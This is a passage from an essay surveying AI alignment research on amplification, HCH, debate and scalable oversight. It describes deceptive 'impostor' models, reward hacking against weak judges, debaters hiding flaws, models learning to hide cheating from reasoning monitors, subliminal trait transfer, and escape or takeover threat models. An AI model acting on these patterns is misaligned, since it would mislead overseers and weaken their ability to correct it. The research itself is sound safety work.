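Christiano thought such procedures could still recognise pictures, and tested this in three rounds of a game. One player says a picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports this with simpler claims, such as that two lines meet at a 60-degree angle. If the players end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge looks at that pixel. Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily. For tasks like translation, he accepted that the overseer might do worse than a person and would have to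 learn to use outside experts safely.

A high-bandwidth overseer keeps human skills and common sense but can be attacked in far more ways. Hubinger still prefers one because he doubts a low-bandwidth overseer can do very much.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Even an honest and careful overseer may be unable to check a long argument. In debate, a method related to approval-based amplification, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides who is right. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had people play both the debaters and the judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no fix for these obfuscated arguments and thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification.

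For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater, Alice, says it is prime. She divides all the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false, and her opponent Bob knows this from the test. But to show which one, he would have to find the factor, and no known method can do that efficiently. If he picks a claim at random, it will probably be true. If he picks the false one, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ranges, and he has the same problem again.

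H faces a similar difficulty when rating a long argument from X. If one of 100 steps is wrong and every step looks plausible, a copy of X that checks one step at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time. H also can't reject every argument in which a critic claims to suspect a flaw, because a dishonest critic can make that claim about a correct argument too.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. Instead of finding the flaw, he estimates probabilities:

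1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and human judgment settles the last one. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong, in proportion to its size.

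In the example, Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and gives each a 90% probability of being true. Suppose Alice picks one at random, says that 90% is too low, and immediately learns whether the claim is true. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob still doesn't know where the factor is.

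But this protection also lets Bob raise the same doubts against a correct argument. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, serious flaws in a few of them won't change the majority. A proof with 100 essential steps is much more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two errors ever occur together, the proof is certain to contain an error.

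Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this fragility with a number ρ. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε. In their example ρ is 4 for the majority of studies, while for the 100-step proof it is 100. They prove two results:

- If Alice is honest, can answer all her subclaims and has a stable argument, she expects to gain at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the number of levels in the argument.
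- For any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average gain below a small limit and needs only moderately more computation than she does, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated.

The proof of the first result assumes that a stable argument exists. Without one, the method rejects even a true claim. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original theorem's definition of stability. The guaranteed gain can also be too small to detect easily among noisy ratings. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096. Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims but over a billion for ten. The second result shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training still has to find one.

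### How oversight holds up against stronger models

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI lab using such oversight methods in production. The evidence comes from experiments, most of which measure whether a weaker judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, which chess players use to compare strength. If the opponent's score in a game is D points higher, the overseer wins with probability

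1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

so a lead of 400 points leaves the overseer with about a 9% chance. Engels and colleagues then compared skill in each game with general ability, measured by a public ranking of chatbots. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the final opponent were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. They allowed a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a stronger one, and chose the best number of steps. Every step had to succeed.

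| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tosses a coin also succeeds 50% of the time. More encouragingly, debate judges improved with general ability while the debaters' scores stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more, because stronger models more often wrote a malicious change that worked, though they didn't hide their changes better. All these estimates extend straight lines fitted to simple games and assume that the steps in a chain are independent, which may not be true of real oversight.

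The gap in ability alone doesn't determine the result. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, and the weaker one judged whether it was correct. In one condition only the proposer argued for its solution, and in the other a critic could also agree or disagree with it. The critic improved the judge's accuracy score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

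In one of the successful pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%. In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. This matters for training because a model that gets approval for a wrong answer learns to repeat it. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement.

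People may benefit more from debate than weaker models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Each chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. When two copies of the model debated, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one side, there was no real change (51.3% to 48.8%). With models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that drop could be due to chance.

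Carro and colleagues also had groups of AI judges discuss their answers. When the judges were all the same model, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In groups of different models, this pattern reversed. HCH consists of copies of one person, so it lacks this diversity.

These tests don't show what happens when a model trains on the judge's approval for many steps. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the approval of a fixed, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The model improved at first, but then its accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This happened sooner with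 an even weaker judge.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. One model learned both roles. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its best accuracy, so the exact stopping point mattered less. The critic raised the best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% achieved by training on correct answers.

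The critic could also game the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a complicated flaw.

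## Why a low loss does not show what the model is doing

Suppose the training signal contained no errors, and X learned to answer every training question exactly as HCH would. Engineers still wouldn't know how X arrives at its answers, so they couldn't be sure what it would do with a question unlike those it trained on.

### Three models with the same answers

Imagine three models that advise the town with the dangerous junction. On every training question they give the same answers with the same probabilities, but for different reasons:

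- The predictor works out what HCH would recommend and outputs that.
- The ally has the same goals as HCH. It wants fewer accidents and recommends whatever it expects to reduce them.
- The impostor wants something unrelated. It expects SGD to change it if its answers differ from HCH's, so it copies HCH until it gets a chance to pursue its own goal.

Now suppose the council asks a new kind of question: how many people will be injured at the junction next year? A high estimate would get the roundabout built. The predictor gives the honest estimate that HCH would give. The ally may exaggerate to prevent accidents, even if nobody in HCH would have lied for this purpose. The impostor gives the honest estimate only while honesty serves its own goal.

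SGD has no reason to prefer the predictor. Let p*(A) be the probability that the target gives answer A, and p(A) the probability that the model gives it. The average gradient on a question is, up to its sign,

Σ p*(A)·∇log p(A) = Σ p*(A)·∇p(A) / p(A)

If the model matches the target, p* and p cancel, leaving Σ∇p(A), the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. SGD therefore leaves each of the three models unchanged, apart from random noise.

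SGD may be more likely to arrive at one of these models than at another. Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias, and the loss alone doesn't determine it. If training favours simple models, it may avoid the impostor, which needs a goal of its own and knowledge of its training as well as everything the predictor needs. But it may also favour the ally, if "fewer accidents" is simpler to represent than the habits of the people in HCH. Hubinger wrote in 2020 that researchers don't understand these biases very well. He and several co-authors later argued that models trained only to predict are the easiest case they know of, because prediction is such a simple objective.

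### The Rubik's Cube program

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky described a related difficulty, which he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Here X stands for a property that engineers want, not for the model X.

Suppose engineers want an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can run each candidate on thousands of scrambled cubes, count its moves and reward the AI accordingly. But one program also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. It passes every test, because the tests only measure how well it solves cubes. To rule out hidden functions in general, the engineers would have to check that nothing in the program serves any other purpose, and they can't write a simple loss function for that.

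In Christiano's slightly different account, training selects only for solving cubes but may produce an AI with aims of its own. That AI then writes programs that both solve cubes and serve its own aims.

Exact imitation would avoid the problem. If a person would write a cube solver without a hidden transmitter, a perfect copy of that person would do the same, and engineers wouldn't need a list of things to look for. Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach.

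But he also thought imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a Go program that beats the Japanese master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play scholars can't distinguish from his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator, but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, a model that imitates people perfectly would probably be smarter than any of them, and engineers would need some reason to trust it with the task.

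### Imitation that is almost right

How much protection remains depends on how the imitation goes wrong. Yudkowsky considered a model that behaves exactly as Christiano would if his IQ were five points lower. If engineers somehow knew that this was the only difference, they could be fairly confident that the model wouldn't hide transmitters in its programs.

Knowing only that people can't tell the model from a person gives no protection against anything people can't detect, such as the transmitter. Numerical closeness doesn't help much either. Changing 20 characters in a 10,000-character program alters only 0.2% of it, but may be enough to disable a security check.

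A low loss has the same weakness. Suppose X copies the amplified system perfectly except that, with probability q, it gives a harmful answer that the amplified system would never give. The KL divergence between them is then

−log(1 − q) ≈ q

Even a divergence as low as 0.001 allows one harmful answer in every thousand. The average also doesn't show whether the errors are harmless slips spread over all topics or harmful answers that X gives only on the questions where they do the most damage.

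### Christiano's answer

Christiano's plan therefore requires only that the imitators never work toward a harmful goal, not that they be exact copies. He proposed two ways to get such imitators.

One is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer examines both the answer and the reasoning behind it. For example, the model could share weights with a second model that explains the first model's decisions. Someone who sees only the finished cube solver may not recognise the transmitter, but an overseer with access to the model's reasoning could find out why the model included the instructions that switch the memory on and off.

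Another approach is to train for the worst case instead of the average. If a model misbehaves on one question in a million, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of catching it. Christiano wanted methods that search for situations where a model is most likely to do harm, prove that it won't, or reveal enough of its internal workings to show whether it would.

Both proposals need an overseer smarter than the model, and amplification is supposed to supply one. If the current X is safe, H and several copies of X can oversee the next version, but if it isn't, they may miss the same faults in the next version. Christiano expected both problems to be hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic. He said he would largely give up hope for his approach if someone convinced him that either problem was impossible to solve.

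### Training against failures that nobody can stage

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* works out one version of this plan. It deals with models that do well in training but behave unacceptably on some other input. It takes two conditions for "acceptable" from Christiano. The first is that a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average should be good enough. The second is that requiring acceptable behavior shouldn't make the task much harder.

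In ordinary adversarial training, a tester looks for questions on which the model fails, and the model then trains on them. But an impostor might wait to misbehave until it sees something a tester can't produce, such as convincing news of an event that hasn't happened yet. In relaxed adversarial training, the tester only has to describe such a situation. The amplified system then inspects the model and estimates how it would behave. If the description fits one question in 10,000, and the system expects the model to misbehave on 30% of these, the estimated risk for a random question is 0.003%.

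X trains to reduce this risk along with its imitation loss. In simplified form, the total loss is

L_total(w) = L(w) + λ·P(w)

where P(w) is the amplified system's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and λ determines how much it counts.

Hubinger compares training on the estimate of X's danger with intermittent oversight, in which the amplified system inspects X only when engineers update the copies that H consults. Between inspections, X might become deceptive and start to hide it. Training on the estimate can steer SGD away from deception from the start, but it can also produce a model with obscure internals that passes inspection without being safe, because SGD reduces the estimate and not the danger itself.

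The overseer's advantage over X is also limited. The overseer is at least as strong as the systems that X learned to imitate, but X may become stronger than those systems if it finds a more compact way to do their work. The overseer may fail even against a weaker model if hiding a plan is easier than detecting one. Hubinger thinks approval-based amplification could make X more prone to deception, because X can earn approval by misleading H. He adds that it could also improve oversight if X learns to give H more helpful information.

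### Myopia as something to check

Deception may be too hard to detect directly, so Hubinger suggests that the overseer check for a simpler property that rules it out. His main candidate is myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, regardless of what the answer will lead to. It therefore has no reason to behave well now in order to do something else later, as a deceptive model does.

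Myopia should also make X more useful. If X were minimizing its total loss over all of training, it might give H blank replies to make H's later answers easier to predict. A myopic X has no such incentive, since it is optimized only to match the present answer.

To verify myopia, the overseer needs to know what it looks like inside a model. Hubinger suggests that it could be a block on certain paths in the model's planning. When a map doesn't match the town, the mapmaker changes only the map. Similarly, a model might foresee the effects of its answer without using them to choose that answer. Hubinger acknowledges that a model with this block could still find or build a plan that lacks the block.

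One commenter pointed out that a system concerned only with the next second might still seize all the resources it could within half a second, if that helped. Another noted that a myopic imitator of HCH has to think about the distant future anyway, since the people in HCH do. So if the overseer finds long-term plans in X, it still has to work out whether X makes them to predict HCH or to achieve something itself.

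### Ngo's objection to myopic training

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that engineers can't get myopic thinking just by training myopically. In myopic training, a supervisor marks each action at once, and later results don't affect the mark. Ngo observes that any such marks are equivalent to rewards for some long-term goal:

reward = mark of this action − γ × best mark available at the next step

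Here γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose an action gets a mark of 9, the best next action gets 8, and γ is 0.9. The reward is 9 − 0.9 × 8 = 9 − 7.2 = 1.8. An agent that adds up its rewards counts 1.8 now and 7.2 from discounted future rewards, which also makes 9. The two agents rank actions identically, so if a kind of thinking such as planning ahead helps one of them score highly, it also helps the other.

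Ngo also doubts that myopic training prevents manipulation. In his example, an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To score the opening paragraph, the supervisor must predict how the book will continue. If the prediction is detailed enough to include the propaganda, reading it makes the supervisor like the plan a little better and give a higher score. If the prediction is too vague to influence the supervisor this way, it may also be too vague to train an AI for other complicated tasks, such as building a rocket.

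Hubinger replied that this doesn't apply to imitative amplification, because H writes an answer without judging what X's answer would achieve, and the loss only measures how close the two answers are. Ngo called this reasonable but didn't expect imitation to compete with other methods. Shah agreed that myopic training probably won't produce myopic thinking, but still defended it, arguing that people who approve individual actions are less likely to encourage a catastrophe by mistake than people who specify a reward. People approving actions can disapprove as soon as they see the AI trying to take over.

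Hubinger's proposal therefore depends on the inspection. Imitative amplification doesn't reward manipulation, but the loss doesn't distinguish a model that imitates HCH's pursuit of a goal from one that simply pursues the goal. Someone in the same discussion asked what would make SGD produce the first rather than the second.

### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), by contrast, think the danger from imitation is small. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitation learner should be a good one. They conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a very careful argument.

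They then reject six arguments for it. Two come from Yudkowsky, and the others from Christiano, the AI researcher David Krueger, the writer Gwern Branwen, and Hubinger with several co-authors. Christiano and Branwen considered their scenarios only possible or plausible. The table summarises the first five.

| Argument | Why imitation might be dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director (Yudkowsky) | A good predictor needs a part that decides what to think about, and this part could seize resources to predict better. | That part has only ever affected a computation, so it has no reason to believe that it can affect the outside world. |
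| Cartesian demon (Christiano) | The predictor may suspect that intelligent beings elsewhere generate its data, and copy harmful "mistakes" they put in. | The same explanation without those beings is simpler. |
| Simplicity of optimality (Krueger) | "Achieve this in the best way" may be simpler than "achieve this as a person would". | People never take over the world to make sure of a result, so the simpler rule doesn't fit the data. |
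| Character destiny (Branwen) | The model may decide that it is writing a story about an AI takeover and continue the story. | A human author couldn't write a takeover plan that works, so an imitation of one wouldn't either. |
| Rational subroutine (Yudkowsky) | A model that can simulate human planning contains a planner, which could seek control. | The planner only outputs plans, and nothing in the model carries them out. |

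The sixth is the deceptive alignment argument, which concerns the impostor. One of Cohen and Hutter's main objections is that nothing in training requires the beliefs the impostor must have: that it is a program on Earth, that SGD may change it, and that its answers will matter after training. A planner inside the network can do its job well even if it believes the world ends when it gives its answer.

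Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the impostor could survive training. It needs one part that predicts people and another that decides whether to use the prediction. During training the decision is always yes, so a fixed "yes" would work just as well, and the weights that make the decision would be more useful for improving the predictions. No real model matches its target perfectly, so SGD keeps changing these weights, and the impostor should gradually turn into a predictor. They compare this to a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music, then trains only on pictures and gets worse at music over time.

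They don't consider this argument conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's architecture. The argument is weaker if the same weights are used both to predict people and to pursue the hidden goal. People make plans, so a model that predicts them needs some ability to plan, and training would preserve that ability.

A commenter on Cohen and Hutter's paper objected that nobody has data on what people would do with the power to dominate everyone else. The objection is more serious for amplification than for ordinary imitation, because X copies a person in the first round but later copies a person with many capable helpers, and no such system has a track record. Cohen and Hutter also limit their conclusion to imitation. They consider AI that plans over long periods to maximise reward a serious danger, so their argument does not support approval-based amplification.

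Using an imitator as a reference does not make reward training safe either. Engineers train many language models for reward with a penalty for moving away from a model that only predicts. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this penalty can fail, because a cautious predictor assigns some probability to strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If it gives a harmful action a probability of 1%, an agent that always takes this action incurs a penalty of only log 100, or about 4.6, which a large enough reward outweighs.

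### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far, the impostor is hypothetical. Experiments have shown something less dramatic, which is that a model can acquire a trait from answers that contain no visible sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. The basic experiment works as follows:

1. Researchers tell a language model that it loves cats, for example. This is the teacher.
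2. The teacher continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The researchers remove any output that refers to the trait.
3. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, trains on these numbers.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The setup in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used 10,000 training samples and 50 test questions.

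Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its liking for cats depends on a, and the numbers it writes depend on 2a + b. The teacher has the same weights as the student, except that its a is 0.1 higher, so its numbers are 0.2 higher. When the student is trained to match those numbers, SGD changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output. It might raise a by 0.04 and b by 0.02. The student now likes cats more, although it trained only on numbers. In a network with a different starting point, the numbers might depend on other weights, and the same training could leave its liking for cats unchanged.

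In line with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later showed that a shared origin isn't necessary, although it helps a great deal when students learn from numbers. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, and counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The effect also occurred with plain SGD on all of the model's weights.

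The advantage of a shared origin mostly disappeared when the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. Those probabilities contain much more information than a list of numbers. For some models, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from this signal. The transfer dropped sharply but didn't stop when teacher and student were the same model.

Researchers disagree about what carries the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced most of the transfer to the few places in a text where teachers with different traits would choose different words or numbers. In the Pythia family of models, however, the frequency of each number alone was enough to produce 40–92% of the transfer, compared with only 5–36% in the OLMo family.

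A judge's ratings can also pass its traits to a student model. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write invented words or numbers, while a judge with a favorite animal, such as the elephant, scored their output. The students never saw anything the judge wrote. In 17 of 46 versions of the experiment, their preferences moved toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, and in many cases the students didn't name the animal more often when asked. Kim and Choi found no transfer from judges of a different model family. When judges liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these tendencies carried over to the students' answers.

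This probably matters for iterated amplification, where the teacher contains slightly older copies of the student that share its starting weights and nearly all of its training. If these copies have a hidden bias, X could keep learning it from answers that are correct and look harmless, and an overseer who reads only the answers would miss it. For the same reason, retraining X from its original model on the old labels may not remove the bias.

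None of these experiments included a person who splits questions and combines the replies. Much of the hidden signal may disappear if H reads the copies' replies and writes an answer in different words, but more of it should get through if H mostly passes on what they wrote. The 2018 method adds another step by having a separate model, H′, write most of the labels. H′ can have different starting weights from X, which may weaken the transfer, but it can still copy X's wording into an answer.

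## Simulating the tree or searching for something that behaves like it

A model's answers and loss don't show why it answers like HCH. Engineers could avoid part of this problem by simulating the tree explicitly. They would train a model to act like one person during one short consultation, put a copy in every position in the tree, and let the copies consult each other as the people in HCH would. An answer takes far more compute this way than from a single model that has learned to skip the consultations, but engineers get a written record of how the copies produced it.

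### Three ways to get an answer

To simulate the tree, engineers first record the question each person receives, the questions they ask, the replies they get and the answer they give. A model P learns from these records to imitate the person, so the resulting tree is HCHᴾ and not P's prediction of HCH.

Iterated amplification runs only one level of consultation at a time and trains X to give the result directly. A direct search doesn't simulate the tree at all. For example, engineers could draw programs at random from all those up to a certain size, discard those that fail a test, and keep the first one that passes. SGD searches much more efficiently than this, but the engineers still specify only the test. If the test is agreement with HCH, the program can reach its answers in any way.

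| Route | Training signal | Cost of one answer at ten levels | What engineers can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simulation | Records of real people doing single consultations | 1,111,111,111 model calls | Every question and reply, but not why a copy wrote it |
| Iterated amplification | Answers that H gives with help from the current X | One call, after ten or more rounds of training | The consultation behind each label, one level deep |
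| Direct search for HCH | HCH's answers or scores, which nobody has, or a substitute | One call, after a search of unknown length | The answers and the model's weights |

Ought compares methods of amplification by how many calls they make to a human worker. Explicit simulation does well on that measure because people only supply the training records, but it needs many model calls. At one cent per call, the ten-level tree would cost about $11 million per answer. If each copy worked for ten seconds and waited for every reply, the answer would take about 350 years. A three-level tree has 111 positions and would cost $1.11, but 111 calls are still too many if a rival's model can do the same work in one. Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom an approach, since other developers wouldn't accept it.

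The tasks in the 2018 experiment have the same problem on a small scale. According to OpenAI, small deductions solve all five, but the effort of combining the deductions by hand grows exponentially.

### Tracing a wrong answer

Hugh's multiplication of 351 by 5019 shows what engineers lose when they give up the tree. Suppose a model now fills each position. The copy at the top asks for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, and the two copies below it ask for 3 × 5019 and 5 × 5019. One of them makes a mistake, and the tree returns 406,539 instead of 1,761,669. The engineers have this record:

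| Question | Replies received | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 351 × 5019 | 150,570 and 250,950 | 406,539 |
| 300 × 5019 | 15,057 | 150,570 |
| 50 × 5019 | 25,095 | 250,950 |
| 3 × 5019 | none | 15,057 |
| 5 × 5019 | none | 25,095 |

The copy at the top added its numbers correctly, so one of the replies it received must be wrong. The reply to 300 × 5019 is too small because the copy that wrote it received the correct figure, 15,057, but added one zero instead of two. A copy is at fault if its answer is wrong even though all the replies it received were right. In the ten-level tree, an engineer who follows a wrong reply down from the top has to check at most 90 replies out of more than a billion.

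The engineers can then find out whether people make the same mistake. They give 100 people the question 300 × 5019 and the reply 15,057. If three people add only one zero, but the model does so in 20 of 100 runs, the model is a poor copy and needs more training records. If people and the model fail equally often, better instructions may help, such as estimating the result first. Engineers can make this comparison at any position in the tree, because a person can do the work there, but not for HCH as a whole.

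Now suppose X has learned from the tree and outputs 406,539 in one step. An engineer can ask X for 300 × 5019, and X may correctly output 1,505,700. This doesn't explain why X output 406,539, because X didn't use the answer to 300 × 5019 to produce it. The engineer might search the old training transcripts and find that an earlier X got 300 × 5019 wrong. But the weights reflect millions of labels, and no record connects 406,539 to any one of them. Running Amplify(H, X) on the original question again shows whether X differs from its teacher, but not why.

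A model found by direct search may never have had a step that corresponds to 300 × 5019. It may round both numbers, recall similar products, or use a method that has no name. It may also get the right product on a question where the people in HCH would make a mistake, and the search would penalize it for that.

Tracing only works if the engineer can recognise a wrong reply. In the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found, everyone may know that one of ten replies is false and still be unable to tell which, even with a complete record.

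### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

A tree can also go wrong even if nobody in it makes a mistake. In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky recalled asking what the tree would look like before any training compresses it. Christiano had described people who live for one day and pass each other's phone numbers around, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

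The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Someone who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese. Searle argued that it doesn't, because nobody and nothing inside it does. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. He argues that if the room orders a meal in Chinese, the person's taste in food has no influence on the order, and that people's good intentions likewise only affect what they understand. Even if they are free to depart from the rules, they can't tell when they should.

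Suppose some copies in the tree produce variations of a plan, others rate them, and others vary the best-rated ones again. Each copy does a small, sensible job, so an engineer who checked the copies one by one would find no mistake. But together they run a genetic algorithm, a search that improves candidates by repeated variation and selection, and it may find a plan whose text exploits weaknesses in the copies that rate it.

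Since good parts don't guarantee a good whole, Yudkowsky concluded that the plan needs some further assumption, and he didn't know which one Christiano had in mind. In his reply, Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimisation together. But he thought that a system becomes harmful only if something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He therefore wanted to start with weak agents that do no such optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He thought that whether this is possible depends on how far people can split up mental work.

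Explicit simulation makes the dispute easier to investigate. Anyone who looked at enough of the record at once could see the rounds of variation and selection, whereas a single network could run a similar search in its activations without writing anything down. But a billion messages are too many for a person to read, so engineers would need software or another tree to search them, and harmful optimisation may not always follow such an obvious pattern.

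### The model in each position

HCH is defined in terms of real people, but a model found by SGD replaces them. Imitating a 15-minute consultation is a smaller target than HCH, and engineers can get much better data for it by choosing a question and paying people to answer it. They still can't infer the model's motives from how well it matches those people, because the predictor, the ally and the impostor could all produce good records of the consultation. Yudkowsky asked why engineers who could trust one powerful AI to imitate people faithfully wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly.

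Scott Garrabrant of MIRI described a further difficulty in a 2021 conversation with Shah. He was interested in AI systems that do science without modelling people, so that overseers could enforce a simple rule against thinking about people at all. Garrabrant thought that 20 years of serious work might make it possible to tell very advanced thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans. But he had no hope of telling a model that is trying to manipulate its overseer from one that is honestly doing its part in amplification, because both have to think about people. An explicit simulation has a model of a person in every position, so the rule can't apply to it.

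Shah replied that the task mostly determines how much a system models people. An amplified system that works on physics may need to know little about them. Garrabrant pointed out that people in amplification judge how a model reasons as well as what it concludes, and that these judgments carry information about the people. Shah accepted this point, which he hadn't considered. He guessed, using numbers he said he was making up, that such feedback might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten but add only 1% in a marketing system.

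He remained more optimistic about oversight, hoping that adversarial tests, inspection of a model's concepts, and checks on what it would have done in other situations would together catch manipulation. He also thought avoiding human models would become more dangerous as systems grew more capable. A science system with its own goals could have reason to learn about people, and might do so very quickly. With amplification, engineers can at least try to teach a system to help. Shah judged a plan based on amplification more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant wanted people to investigate both approaches because their risks differ.

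Garrabrant considered HCH itself much safer than amplification. As a proof of concept, he imagined using a science system to invent brain scanning and build an enormous computer, then running HCH with scanned people in each position instead of learned imitations. This would simulate the tree explicitly. An audience member asked why anyone who had scanned people would arrange them in a tree, when they could let copies of alignment researchers work together in a virtual village for a hundred years.

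### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

The record of a simulated tree contains what the copies write to each other. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so engineers might hope to see how each copy reaches its answer as well. Experiments in 2025 gave mixed results.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the models switched to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded incorrect answers matching a hint. The models learned to exploit this on more than 99% of questions, but in five of six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

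Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to do the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) made the hidden part of a task hard enough that models had to work it out in writing. The models then needed considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people, to get past a monitor that read their reasoning.

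Training can destroy this advantage. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker model caught much of this by reading the cheating model's reasoning. When the researchers also penalised the cheating model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it eventually learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

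The messages between copies are better evidence than a model's private notes. A copy that asked for 300 × 5019 sees only the reply, so whatever it learned from the consultation must be in that text. The reply may still carry more than a reader notices, as experiments on subliminal learning showed. Within a position, small tasks can make the model's work harder to check because it can do them without writing anything down, but they also leave less room for a long hidden calculation. If engineers reward copies for messages that look honest, they risk training the copies to hide misbehavior, as happened in the experiments by Baker and colleagues.

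### Hubinger's case for a single imitator

Explicit simulation is too expensive for large trees, so some researchers hope to find a single model that imitates HCH and is safe for other reasons. Under the username evhub, Hubinger (2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, sketched such a plan:

1. Describe a simple class of agents that can do everything we want from a powerful AI but never have a reason to deceive us.
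2. Develop a test that recognises members of this class, at least among models that aren't already deceptive.
3. Early in training, before the model is capable of deception, use the test to get a model that belongs to the class.
4. Make sure that every further step of training keeps it there.

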